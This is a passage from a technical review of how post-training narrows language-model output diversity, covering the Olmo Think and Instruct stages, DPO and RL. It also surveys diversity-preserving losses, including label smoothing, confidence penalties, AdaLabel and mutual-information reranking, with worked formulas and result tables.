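Supervised fine-tuning on two teachers' reasoning removed 62% of the base model's diversity. The loss ranged from 45% on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, to 80% on XSum, a news summarisation task. On contested questions from the PRISM dataset it was 75%. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that two teachers cannot represent the range of views such questions call for. Diversity also fell more on easy tasks with one dominant method than on hard ones. The Think model kept 36% of the base model's diversity on grade-school mathematics, where it was right 92% of the time, and 54% on geometry problems, where it was right about half the time.

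Supervised fine-tuning left the Instruct model with a smaller loss of diversity, 38%. This model started from the collapsed Think model, so the second round of fine-tuning added diversity. Embedding distance rose on 13 of the 15 tasks, and the median task regained 40% of what it had lost. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, embedding distance rose from 0.12 to 0.33, close to the base model's 0.35.

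Ordinary supervised fine-tuning made the model's answers less varied with one dataset and more varied again with another, which is some of the strongest evidence that the choice of data affects diversity. Some of the added variety consisted of mistakes, since accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 92% to 73%. But the correct answers also became more varied. On algebra problems, the average distance between correct answers fell from 0.119 in the base model to 0.051 in the Think model, then rose to 0.110 after Instruct fine-tuning.

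The Instruct model's more varied outputs helped when it had several attempts at a problem. After supervised fine-tuning, it solved 56.2% of algebra problems on the first attempt and 83.2% within 16 attempts. The Think model solved 76.4% on the first attempt and 78.8% within 16.

### Where the later stages narrow the output

DPO removed little diversity from the Think models but 23% of the base model's diversity from the Instruct models, which had more left. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to DPO's updates, which depend on the difference between the better and the worse answer in each pair. If a model already gives nearly all its probability to one kind of answer, both answers are likely to be of that kind, so the updates are small. If the model still spreads its probability widely, DPO makes many of the less favoured answers less likely.

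DPO removed 63% of the base model's diversity from Instruct on CRUXEval, which asks a model to predict a program's output, but restored 21% on grade-school mathematics. Reinforcement learning then removed 37% on the mathematics task, probably because its automatic reward favoured one dominant method.

The Think and Instruct models finished with about the same diversity, 38% and 34% of the base model's. Karouzos and colleagues infer that the training data determine when diversity falls and how sharply, but not its final level. They expect broader data to slow the loss, and think that raising the final level would probably require changing the training objectives. Their inference rests on two training routes that share the same later stages, and the Instruct route also inherited the Think model's narrowness.

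RL-Zero's 93% is weaker evidence for skipping supervised fine-tuning than it appears, because most of these models had changed little in other respects too. They solved between 50% and 61% of grade-school mathematics problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model. An AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time.

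One RL-Zero model improved without losing overall variety. After longer training on code, its first-attempt success rate on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, rose from 1.6% to 66.5%. Its embedding distance was 0.44, compared with 0.41 for the base model. But its correct programs were more alike than the Instruct model's, with an average distance of 0.07 compared with 0.09.

Models rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity on average, while those rewarded for working code kept 88%. Karouzos and colleagues think a pass-or-fail reward, such as whether a program passes its tests, narrows the range of answers more than a looser reward does.

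### Varied wording, similar meaning

The measure of distinct phrases rose from an average of 0.42 in the base model to 0.58 in the final Think model, although it fell on five of the 15 tasks. Over the same training, embedding distance fell from 0.32 to 0.12, and the Vendi Score fell from about 3.4 effective answers out of 16 to about 1.8.

The contrast was sharpest in story writing. The score for distinct phrases rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20 and the effective number of stories fell from 6.9 to 2.6. The AI judge nevertheless preferred the Think model's stories to the base model's 97% of the time. The Think model is clearly better for a reader who wants one story, but if many readers each ask for one, their stories will be much more alike.

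These findings seem to conflict with Klypa and Cherednichenko's, in which the overlap in wording rose steeply. But Self-BLEU compares each answer with the others, while the phrase measure counts distinct phrases in the whole pool of answers, so repetition within one answer also lowers the phrase score. Base models are prone to such repetition, and part of the rise in the Think model's score may come from repeating itself less. Klypa and Cherednichenko also limited answers to 64 tokens, whereas the Olmo answers to story prompts averaged about 700 words. Short answers to simple questions leave less room for different wording.

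Logical contradiction changed less than embedding distance. A score of 1 means the answers are neutral towards each other on average, and a higher score means they contradict each other more than they agree. On the contested questions, the base model scored 1.09, the final Think model 1.04 and the final Instruct model 0.95. The Think model still gave answers that disagreed, but Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the disagreement reflected different viewpoints or just inconsistency. None of their measures can identify which perspectives have disappeared.

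Embeddings can miss other kinds of sameness. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* examines how stories open and the emotional course they follow. Both became less varied after post-training, even with methods designed to preserve diversity. A remedy that improves a score based on wording or embeddings may therefore still leave a model writing the same kind of story.

### Answering without the reasoning trace

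The Think models write long reasoning before they answer, and this format might itself make their answers more alike. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues started each reply with an empty reasoning section, so the model had to answer immediately. On 12 of the 15 tasks, the final Think model's embedding distance changed by only −0.06 to +0.05. They conclude that the loss of diversity comes from what the model learned in training, and that users cannot undo it by turning the reasoning off.

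Removing the reasoning did make answers worse. Accuracy fell by 18 percentage points on grade-school mathematics, 28 on algebra and 32 on HumanEval.

Karouzos and colleagues state that this change restored diversity in no case, but their scores for the three summarisation tasks show otherwise:

| Task | Embedding distance: base / with reasoning / without | Wins against reference summaries: base / with reasoning / without |
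|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (Reddit posts) | 0.35 / 0.16 / 0.32 | 26% / 38% / 13% |
| CNN/DailyMail (news) | 0.28 / 0.09 / 0.22 | 48% / 98% / 50% |
| XSum (news) | 0.45 / 0.09 / 0.17 | 27% / 96% / 74% |

Summaries of Reddit posts regained almost all of the base model's variety but were worse than the base model's summaries, so much of the regained variety probably came from differences in their faults. The general conclusion still holds for most tasks, and in these exceptions users still don't get answers that are both varied and good.

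### Removed errors and real narrowing

A base model that is often wrong can be wrong in many ways. Training that removes its mistakes lowers its diversity score, and nobody would want those mistakes back. Karouzos and colleagues therefore separated this effect from real narrowing on six tasks where a program can check the answers. They measured embedding distance twice, once among all 16 answers and once among the correct ones only. The part of the loss that also appears among the correct answers is real narrowing:

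real share = fall in distance among correct answers / fall in distance among all answers

On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, the distance among all answers fell from 0.291 in the base model to 0.069 in the final Instruct model, a drop of 0.222. Among correct answers it fell from 0.196 to 0.058, a drop of 0.138. The real share is 0.138/0.222, or 62%. The same calculation for the other tasks gives these figures:

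| Task | All answers: base / Instruct | Correct answers: base / Instruct | Real share |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions) | 0.349 / 0.154 | 0.333 / 0.155 | 91% |
| Algebra | 0.146 / 0.057 | 0.119 / 0.057 | 70% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 0.172 / 0.078 | 0.135 / 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP (code) | 0.291 / 0.069 | 0.196 / 0.058 | 62% |
| Geometry | 0.198 / 0.101 | 0.145 / 0.087 | 60% |
| HumanEval (code) | 0.411 / 0.093 | 0.123 / 0.091 | 10% |

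Karouzos and colleagues themselves report that real narrowing accounts for 83% of the diversity loss on IFEval, 57% to 64% on the mathematics tasks, 38% on MBPP and under 10% on HumanEval. Most of these figures are close enough to the table to support the same reading, but the MBPP figure is not. Their scores for the final Think model give 65% on MBPP, close to the 62% for Instruct. The published 38% may instead be the share due to removed errors, since it equals 100% minus 62%. If so, real narrowing accounts for most of the loss on five of the six tasks.

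The HumanEval result needs caution because the distance among correct answers can be measured only for problems with at least two correct answers. The base model solved just 14% of the HumanEval problems in 16 attempts, so its figure covers at most 23 of the 164, while the Instruct model's figure covers nearly all of them. The problems the base model solved were probably the easiest ones, where even a varied model would write similar programs.

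Karouzos and colleagues also compared the structure of the correct programs. They broke each program's syntax tree into small parts and measured how few parts two programs shared, with 1 meaning none. On HumanEval, the base and Instruct models both scored about 0.59. On MBPP, the score fell from 0.93 for the base model to 0.69 for Instruct and 0.59 for Think, so the fine-tuned models' correct solutions had become more alike in structure as well as in meaning.

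Even the base model's correct answers to mathematics problems varied little. On grade-school mathematics, it had 1.7 effective answers among the 8 or 9 correct ones in a typical set of 16, while the final Think model had 1.3 among about 15. A loss of this size matters little to a user who wants the right answer, but it does matter for methods that use many attempts. A majority vote over 16 answers raised the base model's score on these problems by 24 percentage points and the Think model's by 0.4.

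A narrower output distribution does the most harm when the favoured answer is wrong. On TruthfulQA, the share of questions answered correctly at least once in 16 attempts fell from 28.5% for the base model to 19.3% for Think and 19.6% for Instruct. On the first attempt, the three models had similarly low scores of 10.0%, 8.6% and 8.1%.

Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning*, found a similar pattern during supervised fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. As the chance of success at the first attempt rose, the chance of success within k attempts dropped quickly, and later reinforcement learning did not restore it. In the Olmo models, success within k attempts fell on TruthfulQA but not on mathematics, where the gain in accuracy made up for the lost variety. The Think model solved 78.8% of algebra problems within 16 attempts, against 75.6% for the base model.

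Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, applied the same idea to open-ended tasks by measuring diversity only among answers that reach a quality threshold. Preference-tuned models varied less in wording and sentence structure than base models, but their good answers were more diverse. The base model's lead in overall diversity can therefore disappear when only good answers count, though it mostly remained on the checkable Olmo tasks.

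### Temperature, starting points and the loss itself

The low sampling temperature of 0.6 could itself have reduced diversity. At the developers' recommended setting for the base model, a temperature of 1 with nucleus sampling at 0.7, its embedding distance was 0.37, and at 0.6 it was 11% lower. This difference is far smaller than the 62% lost in fine-tuning, so the choice of temperature cannot explain the collapse. But Karouzos and colleagues did not test the fine-tuned models at a temperature of 1.

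The effect of broader data is harder to judge because the Instruct models started from the Think stage. A model fine-tuned on the Instruct data directly from the base model might have lost less than 38%, because it would not have had to recover from that stage. Besides the change in the number of teachers, the Instruct data left out the reasoning traces and added function calls, which let a model operate other software. Any of these changes could have contributed to the recovery. A separate experiment by Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, supports the role of the sources. They found that fine-tuning on machine-generated text from several sources can reduce the loss of diversity.

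The Olmo comparison doesn't show whether cross-entropy is at fault, because Karouzos and colleagues did not vary the loss and the data separately. Their explanation involves both, since cross-entropy makes the model reproduce the teachers' narrow range. With the same two teachers, another loss might have kept more of the base model's alternatives, or it might not have. Testing this requires training the same base model on the same examples with different losses.

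## Label smoothing and entropy penalties

Long before chat models, researchers changed the training loss to keep models from becoming overconfident. Label smoothing and the confidence penalty both reward a model for spreading probability over the whole vocabulary. Label smoothing became common in machine translation, where it improves quality. But translation systems usually search for the most probable sentence, whereas chat models usually sample, so probability on unsuitable words does far more harm in chat models.

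### Label smoothing

Szegedy and colleagues introduced label smoothing in 2015 to improve Inception, an image classifier. It replaces the one-hot target t with a mixture of that target and a uniform distribution over the vocabulary:

t′(a) = (1 − γ) × t(a) + γ/V

V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and γ is the strength, usually 0.1. With four tokens and γ = 0.1, the observed token's target falls from 1 to 0.925, and each of the others gets 0.025.

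Cross-entropy against any target is lowest when the model's distribution equals that target. A one-hot target has no finite optimum, but a smoothed one does, because every token's target is above zero. At the optimum, the observed token's logit exceeds every other logit by

log(1 + V × (1 − γ)/γ)

This gap is 3.61 for four tokens and 13.96 for a vocabulary of 128,000. The gradient on each logit is still the model's probability minus the target, so in the four-token case training lowers the observed token's probability once it exceeds 0.925.

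Label smoothing gives every unobserved token the same target probability. If *coffee* is the observed word in a vocabulary of 128,000, *tea* gets a target of 0.0000008, the same as any nonsensical token. More data does not remove this flaw. If a context recurs many times and people choose between two words 60/40, the optimum under label smoothing is 54% and 36%, with the other 10% spread over the vocabulary, whereas plain cross-entropy would converge to 60/40.

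### The confidence penalty

Pereyra and colleagues (2017) left the one-hot target alone and subtracted a multiple of the model's entropy from the loss:

L = −log q(w) − β × H(q)

The optimum is finite here too. For any given probability s on the observed token, entropy is highest when the other tokens share the rest equally, so each gets r = (1 − s)/(V − 1). Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives

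log(s/r) = 1/(β × s)

The left side is the logit gap, and the right side is finite whenever β is above zero. The equation has no closed solution, but it is easy to solve numerically. For a vocabulary of 128,000 the results are as follows:

| Penalty strength β | Probability of the observed token | Total for all other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.9997 | 0.03% |
| 0.06 | 0.993 | 0.7% |
| 0.08 | 0.90 | 10% |
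| 0.10 | 0.77 | 23% |
| 0.20 | 0.43 | 57% |

When β is below 0.05, the penalty has almost no effect on the optimum, but raising β to 0.1 moves nearly a quarter of the probability to tokens that did not occur. The change is abrupt because r grows exponentially as 1/β falls, and its effect is summed over 128,000 tokens.

### Two directions of the same divergence

Meister, Salesky and Cotterell (2020), in *Generalized Entropy Regularization*, showed that the two methods are closely related. Each adds a penalty for distance from the uniform distribution u, and they differ only in the direction of the KL divergence:

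label smoothing: −log q(w) + β × KL(u‖q)

confidence penalty: −log q(w) + β × KL(q‖u)

Apart from a constant factor, label smoothing with γ = 0.1 is the same as a β of 0.11 in this form.

KL(u‖q) weights every token in the vocabulary equally. If the model's probability for even one token approaches zero, the penalty approaches infinity, so the model can't rule out any token. KL(q‖u) weights tokens by the model's own probabilities, so a token with a probability near zero contributes almost nothing, and the penalty never exceeds log V. Meister and colleagues consider this difference an argument against label smoothing, because learning a language includes learning which sequences should not occur.

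They joined the two penalties into one family with a parameter α between 0 and 1:

J_α = [H((1 − α)u + αq) − (1 − α)H(u) − αH(q)] / (α(1 − α))

The numerator is the entropy of a mixture of u and q minus the weighted average of their entropies. J_α becomes the confidence penalty as α approaches 0 and label smoothing as α approaches 1.

They trained translation models with many combinations of α and β to compare members of the family. The table gives each model's entropy as a share of the maximum possible and its BLEU score under beam search.

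| Training | German–English (WMT) | German–English (IWSLT) | French–English (TED talks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 0.11 / 31.1 | 0.10 / 35.7 | 0.15 / 35.2 |
| Label smoothing, γ = 0.1 | 0.23 / 31.3 | 0.18 / 36.9 | 0.18 / 36.5 |
| Label smoothing, tuned | 0.38 / 31.7 | 0.40 / 37.2 | 0.47 / 37.5 |
| Confidence penalty, tuned | 0.55 / 31.6 | 0.81 / 37.5 | 0.86 / 37.4 |
| Best member of the family | 0.47 / 32.0 | 0.56 / 37.5 | 0.37 / 37.6 |

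All the tuned penalties beat the standard setting of 0.1 and differed little from one another. As entropy increased, BLEU rose and then fell, following roughly the same curve for every penalty. Entropy explained much more of the variation in BLEU than α did, with a normalised mutual information of about 0.25 against 0.05, where 0 means that one quantity carries no information about the other. Meister and colleagues conclude that there is nothing special about label smoothing, and that developers might do better to tune a model to a chosen entropy.

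Meister and colleagues still recommend the confidence penalty, or another member of the family with α below 1. When α was near 0, a wider range of β gave good results, so the strength was easier to set. These models could also give tokens probabilities closer to zero. Among models matched for entropy, those trained with the confidence penalty gave 54% of words a probability below 0.000045, compared with 38% for label smoothing. Pereyra and colleagues had found label smoothing better for translation, which Meister and colleagues attribute to a coarse search over few strengths.

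The pattern also held in an experiment that fine-tuned BART, a pretrained text-to-text model, to summarise news. Each of three penalties raised its ROUGE-L score, which measures overlap with a reference summary, from 40.5 to 40.8 or 40.9. The three models had almost identical entropies, at 0.19 to 0.20 of the maximum, up from 0.08 without a penalty.

### What the uniform tail costs

None of these scores involves sampling. If a model with a vocabulary of 128,000 exactly matched its smoothed target, with a smoothing strength of 0.1, about one in ten of its sampled tokens would come from the uniform part of the target. The probability that a 100-token sample contains no such tokens is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, so practically every sample would contain several random tokens.

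Beam search would hardly be affected, because it compares individual sequences. The best 100-token sequence also has a probability of only 0.00003, but replacing one of its tokens with a given random token divides that probability by about 1.15 million. Sampling is affected because it depends on the total probability of all the faulty sequences, which is very high because there are so many of them.

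Meister and colleagues measured this difference on a German–English validation set. The columns group their models by entropy, again as a share of the maximum, and the figures are BLEU scores.

| Decoding | Up to 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.45 | 0.45 to 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.75 | Above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 32.8 | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.4 | 33.1 |
| Beam search, 5 beams | 34.3 | 35.0 | 35.1 | 34.9 | 34.6 |
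| Plain sampling | 26.0 | 15.2 | 11.3 | 5.1 | 1.5 |

The models with the highest entropy translated slightly better under beam search than those with the lowest, but their samples were nearly useless. The translation results therefore don't support using these penalties when a user wants several different answers from one model.

Meister and colleagues suggest that a lower sampling temperature might repair the samples. It would in the idealised case, where a temperature of 0.6 cuts the total probability of the uniform part from 10% to about 0.001% per token, but only sharpens a 60/40 choice between two good words to 66/34. Real distributions also contain unsuitable tokens with probabilities well above the uniform level, and those are harder to remove.

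Trained models do not match the smoothed target exactly, partly because the final layer computes all 128,000 logits from a context vector with a few thousand entries. To give every unobserved token the same logit, whichever token is observed, that vector would need almost as many entries as the vocabulary has tokens. In practice, some unobserved tokens get more than an equal share of the remaining probability.

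The effect of label smoothing also depends on where training starts. A translation model trained from scratch begins with a nearly uniform distribution, and label smoothing keeps its tail from falling far below γ/V. A pretrained language model already gives many tokens probabilities far below that level, and the upward push on each token's logit is tiny. If a token started at a probability of one in ten billion and training updated its logit directly with a learning rate of 1, it would need more than 11 million steps to reach its smoothed target. Shared weights speed this up because the same push recurs at every position, but a short fine-tuning run may still raise the tail much less than the target implies.

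Finally, the next token in new text is uncertain, and this uncertainty adds to the entropy from the uniform part of the smoothed targets. A model that matched the targets exactly would have about 0.13 of the maximum entropy, but Meister and colleagues' models with γ = 0.1 had 0.18 to 0.23.

### Calibration, distillation and repetition

Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, found that label smoothing brings a model's confidence closer to its accuracy. They also found that it makes a model a worse teacher for distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's output probabilities. A student learns partly from the differences between the probabilities its teacher gives to wrong answers, and label smoothing pulls those differences towards zero by giving every wrong answer the same target probability. The same loss of ranking would affect anyone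 who samples alternative answers from the teacher.

Higher entropy does not necessarily improve calibration. *Adaptive Label Smoothing with Self-Knowledge in Natural Language Generation* (Lee, Cheung and Zhang, 2022) compared several methods on three small translation datasets using expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Plain cross-entropy produced overconfident models with an error of 13 to 15 percentage points. Uniform label smoothing reduced the error to between 6 and 9 points.

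The confidence penalty raised the error to between 44 and 48 points, the worst of any method, although its BLEU scores beat those of label smoothing on all three datasets. These models were severely underconfident. Lee and colleagues had set β to 0.78, following Meister and colleagues. At this setting, with an illustrative vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, the equation above gives the observed token a probability of only about 0.17 at the optimum. Every other token is far less probable, so the search still finds the right word, but the probabilities are a poor guide to how likely the word is to be right.

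Label smoothing also hardly affected repetitive loops when Riley and Chiang shortened source sentences to make translation more open-ended, although at every level of shortening it raised the entropy and reduced the share of the model's probability that 1,000 samples covered. Beam search's tendency to produce sentences of the wrong length didn't change either. The only visible change in length was that sampled sentences went from slightly shorter than the human translations to slightly longer. Open-endedness and smoothing both increase entropy, but only open-endedness increased looping, so Riley and Chiang conclude that the spread of the distribution cannot be the whole cause. They note that Peters and Martins (2021) found that label smoothing did affect length.

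In Li and Lu's translation experiment, label smoothing cut the overlap between samples by more than two thirds. To see how the probability was distributed, they added up the probabilities of the 200 best hypotheses from beam search. With label smoothing, the total rose in nearly a straight line, so each further hypothesis was almost as probable as the one before. They describe the probability as smeared evenly over the space of hypotheses. The overlap between samples from such a model can fall because of random tokens as well as good synonyms.

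Combining label smoothing with a mixed loss, which moves part of the target to the model's own top choice, gave the best beam-search quality of the four models, at 26.75 BLEU against 26.48 for smoothing alone. Overlap between samples rose from 5.22 to 7.79. Both changes improved beam-search quality, although label smoothing flattens the output distribution and the mixed loss sharpens it.

### Smoothing towards suitable alternatives

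A natural fix is to keep the softened target but give the remaining probability to words that fit the context. *Diversifying Dialog Generation via Adaptive Label Smoothing* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) did this for chatbots that answered too many prompts with phrases like "I don't know". Its method, AdaLabel, also adjusts how much probability the observed word receives. In the paper's example, "I make the robots seem more" is followed by *human*, and *fun* should get more of the remaining probability than *bank*.

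The target for the observed word depends on the model's current confidence. If the model's top choice is the observed word with a probability of 0.6, the target is also 0.6, and training does not push that word any higher. If the model prefers another word, the target for the observed word is

1 − (q(w)/q_max)² × (1 − q_max)

where q_max is the probability of the top choice. For example, if the observed word has 0.2 and the top choice has 0.4, the target is 1 − 0.25 × 0.6, or 0.85. Rare words that the model has barely learned therefore get almost the full push of ordinary cross-entropy. A lower bound keeps the observed word ahead of every alternative in the target.

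A small one-layer network, trained alongside the chatbot, distributes the remaining probability. It reads the words on both sides of the missing word, but not the word itself. AdaLabel discards this network's top-ranked candidate and everything below rank 500.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained each model from scratch on everyday conversations (DailyDialog) or film subtitles (OpenSubtitles). The models answered the test prompts using greedy decoding. The table shows what share of the word pairs across all answers were distinct, and what share of the words were rare in the training data.

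| Training | Distinct word pairs: DailyDialog / OpenSubtitles | Rare words: DailyDialog / OpenSubtitles |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 9.4% / 9.9% | 3.0% / 0.8% |
| Uniform label smoothing | 8.8% / 13.1% | 2.4% / 0.5% |
| Confidence penalty | 12.9% / 12.7% | 4.1% / 1.0% |
| AdaLabel | 23.5% / 22.9% | 8.5% / 1.5% |
| Human answers | 37.7% / 43.2% | 13.7% / 4.8% |

Uniform smoothing made the answers less varied on one dataset and more varied on the other, and reduced rare words on both. AdaLabel roughly doubled the share of distinct word pairs. When the researchers kept its adaptive strength but spread the remaining probability uniformly, the share on DailyDialog was only 15.0%, so much of the gain comes from how AdaLabel divides that probability among the alternative words.

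Human judges found AdaLabel's answers more informative than those of uniform smoothing on both datasets. They preferred AdaLabel overall by only 2.7 and 5.3 percentage points, and these differences were not statistically significant. The experiment also measured variety between answers to different prompts, with one greedy answer per prompt. This doesn't show whether answers to the same prompt would vary, because a model can say "I don't know" less often and still answer a repeated question the same way each time.

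Lee and colleagues took the alternatives from an earlier version of the same model. After each pass over the data, they chose whichever past checkpoint had translated the validation set best, and they mixed its probabilities into the target. The weight on the checkpoint is

1 − H(q)/log V

so a peaked prediction gets heavy smoothing and a flat one gets little. Suppose the weight is 0.8, the earlier checkpoint gave the observed word 0.7, and the current model gives it 0.9. The target is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.76, and training pushes the word's probability down. Earlier checkpoints tend to be less confident, which makes this reversal common for overconfident predictions.

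This method had the highest BLEU score on all three datasets, 1.4 to 3.8 points above plain cross-entropy. It also reduced the calibration error to between 1.8 and 4.8 points. Both components mattered when tested separately on the IWSLT German–English data. With the earlier checkpoint but a fixed weight, the calibration error was 13.6, about the same as with no smoothing. With the adaptive weight but a uniform distribution in place of the checkpoint, it was 18.8, worse than plain cross-entropy, because the model became underconfident.

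Both methods work one token at a time, so a softened target can still combine words that do not belong in the same sentence. Lukasik, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Label Smoothing for Sequence to Sequence Problems*, smoothed over whole sentences. For each target translation, they used BERT, a pretrained language model, to find the 100 most similar sentences in the training data. They kept the five with the greatest word overlap and trained the model to give those some probability too:

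L = −log q(y | x) − (α/5) × Σ log q(y′ | x)

Here y is the reference translation, and the sum runs over the five related sentences y′. For "Yesterday, he scored a 94 on his final", the best match was "He had 94 points in the final test yesterday". The next best was about a child's score on the Apgar test, a check on newborn babies, so the method rewards some sentences that are plainly wrong translations.

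| Training | English–German | English–Czech | English–French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 28.03 | 21.19 | 39.66 |
| Uniform label smoothing | 28.72 | 21.47 | 39.87 |
| Related sentences, α = 0.1 | 29.99 | 22.82 | 39.84 |
| Related sentences, α = 0.01 | 29.51 | 22.30 | 40.82 |

The method clearly improved BLEU scores on English–German and English–Czech, but on English–French only the weaker setting helped. Filtering by word overlap was necessary for any improvement, and on English–Czech, keeping five sentences worked better than keeping three or ten. Lukasik and colleagues did not measure the variety of the model's samples. Their method also needs a dataset that contains near-paraphrases of each answer, which are easier to find in translation data than in a set of one-off instructions with long responses.

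### Entropy terms in language-model fine-tuning

Li and colleagues, who were looking for alternatives to cross-entropy in fine-tuning, also tried adding an entropy term to it and explained why they expected this to fail. The derivative of entropy with respect to the probability q(a) of token a is −(1 + log q(a)). This is 2.0 for a token with a probability of 0.05 and 12.8 for a token with a probability of one in a million, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Moving probability to the least likely tokens therefore raises entropy fastest, and in a language model those tokens are mostly nonsense.

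Training acts on logits, so each push also scales with the token's own probability. Combining the two terms, a gradient step of size 1 changes the logit of an unobserved token by

q(a) × [β × (−log q(a) − H) − 1]

The −1 comes from cross-entropy and lowers the logit, and the rest comes from the entropy term. A token's logit rises only if its surprise, −log q(a), exceeds the entropy by more than 1/β.

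Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.90 to the observed word *coffee*, 0.05 to *tea* and one in a million to each of 50,000 unsuitable tokens. The entropy is 0.94. With β = 0.1, the bracket is −0.79 for *tea*, so *tea* still loses about four fifths of what it would lose under plain cross-entropy. The bracket is +0.29 for the unsuitable tokens, so they rise. Apart from *coffee*, only tokens with a probability below about 0.00002 gain. A larger β would make *tea* fall less, but it would also raise the unsuitable tokens much more.

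Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B with entropy weights of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and 0.1 worked best overall. But text sampled from that model contained foreign word fragments and stray pieces of code in otherwise fluent sentences about Atlantis. When asked for a single-digit number, the model gave several nonsensical tokens a probability above one in ten thousand each. For a vocabulary of this size, the table of optima above suggests that weights of 0.01 and 0.001 are too weak to change much, while 0.1 already favours a heavy tail. Li and colleagues tested no weight between 0.01 and 0.1, so their results do not show how well a carefully tuned penalty could do.

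In *Learning While Staying Curious*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested that range by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B for three epochs on 46,000 mathematics problems with solutions from DeepSeek-R1. Small weights on the entropy term barely changed the entropy. At 0.08 and above, some distributions became almost uniform and training became unstable, which is close to the weight at which the calculated tail becomes large. Even a weight of 0.06 did not reliably improve accuracy, and the extra entropy did not raise the chance of solving a problem within 32 attempts.

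Their main comparison averaged accuracy over six sets of mathematics problems and three tests outside the training subject, covering general knowledge and science.

| Model | Mathematics | Other subjects | Average token entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 21.2 | 40.6 | 0.15 |
| Plain cross-entropy | 48.5 | 51.3 | 0.31 |
| Cross-entropy plus entropy | 48.1 | 50.4 | 0.36 |

The entropy term raised entropy by about a sixth and lowered both averages slightly. On mathematics, the penalised model did better on three of the six problem sets and worse on the other three. The result is better read as no gain than as proof of harm. Plain fine-tuning had doubled the entropy of the base model, which was already specialised in mathematics, so cross-entropy training did not make this model more peaked.

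Wang, Gu and colleagues blame the fact that the penalty applies equally at every position. It flattens the model's predictions for a name or a number, where the model should stay confident, as well as for a word like "wait" or "alternatively", where the reasoning could continue in several ways. When they applied the penalty only to the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy, the average on other subjects rose to 52.3, above plain cross-entropy.

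## Losses that reweight tokens or penalise generic text

Entropy penalties act on the whole distribution. Other methods keep cross-entropy but change each token's weight in the loss, or add a penalty for particular words that the model overuses. The earliest of these methods were designed to make chatbot replies less bland.

### Bland replies and mutual information

In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) trained a neural chatbot on 20 million exchanges from film subtitles. When asked "what is your name", it rated "I don't know" as more probable than "My name is Robert", with average log-probabilities per token of −0.91 and −1.55. A stock reply fits almost any message, while the probability of a specific reply is split among many names and wordings. Four stock phrases made up 32% of the chatbot's replies, although only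 0.45% of the training sentences contained "I don't know".

The replies came from beam search with 200 beams. On a similar model trained on Twitter conversations, greedy decoding searched less thoroughly and produced slightly more varied replies. So the blandness was partly a matter of decoding, but Li, Galley and colleagues blamed the objective. It rewards a reply y for being probable given the message x, and ignores how probable y is after any message at all. They proposed maximum mutual information (MMI), which scores a reply by

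log [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))] = log p(y | x) − log p(y)

Here p(y) is the reply's probability with no message. A weight λ sets the strength of the penalty:

score(y) = log p(y | x) − λ log p(y)

Suppose "I don't know" has a probability of 0.02 after the message and 0.0045 in general, while "My name is Robert" has a probability of 0.005 after the message and 0.0001 in general. "I don't know" ranks first under plain likelihood. With λ = 0.5, the scores are −1.21 and −0.69 respectively, so "My name is Robert" ranks first.

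Bayes' theorem gives an equivalent score, apart from a term that is the same for every reply:

(1 − λ) log p(y | x) + λ log p(x | y)

A second model, trained to predict messages from replies, estimates p(x | y), the probability of message x given reply y. The reply "I don't know" scores low because it reveals little about the message.

Despite the paper's title, Li, Galley and colleagues trained ordinary maximum likelihood models and applied MMI only when choosing a reply. They found the objective hard to adapt to neural training, and each new value of λ would have meant training from scratch. Both versions of MMI still needed a workaround. Subtracting log p(y) penalises fluent sentences as well as dull ones, which made the output ungrammatical, so they applied the penalty only to the first few words. The reverse model can score only a finished reply, so they used it to re-rank the list that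 beam search had produced.

The table gives the number of distinct word pairs as a share of all generated words, followed by BLEU.

| Method | Twitter | Film subtitles |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 10.7% / 4.31 | 1.4% / 1.28 |
| Penalty on log p(y) | 17.5% / 4.86 | 6.6% / 1.74 |
| Re-ranking with the reverse model | 27.0% / 5.22 | 3.0% / 1.44 |

Re-ranking helped the subtitle model less because most of the replies in its lists were dull. Human judges preferred the re-ranked Twitter replies to the baseline's by a small but significant margin, though they had been told to favour specific replies over generic ones. Like the AdaLabel results, the word-pair figures measure variety across replies to different messages, not among several replies to the same message.

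MMI led to several beam-search methods aimed at more diverse candidates. But Jiang and de Rijke, in *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?* (2018), pointed to the extra computation a reverse model requires and the dependence on long candidate lists. When Jiang, Ren and colleagues reran both versions of MMI in *Improving Neural Response Diversity with Frequency-Aware Cross-Entropy Loss* (2019), the version with a reverse model reduced variety on Twitter data. On subtitles, both versions did worse than training the baseline a little longer with smaller batches.

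### Weighting words by frequency

Jiang and colleagues addressed the problem during training. They attributed both bland replies and overconfidence to what they called loss imbalance. A frequent word accumulates a larger total loss over training, so the model learns to favour it. As evidence, they noted that their baseline began 72% of its test replies with "i", compared with 14% of the training replies.

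That comparison is weaker than it looks because the baseline used greedy decoding. A model that gave "i" a probability of exactly 14% as the first word of every reply, and every other word less, would start all its replies with "i". Frequent words should also have a high probability where people use them often, and the gradients of cross-entropy balance when the model's probabilities match that usage.

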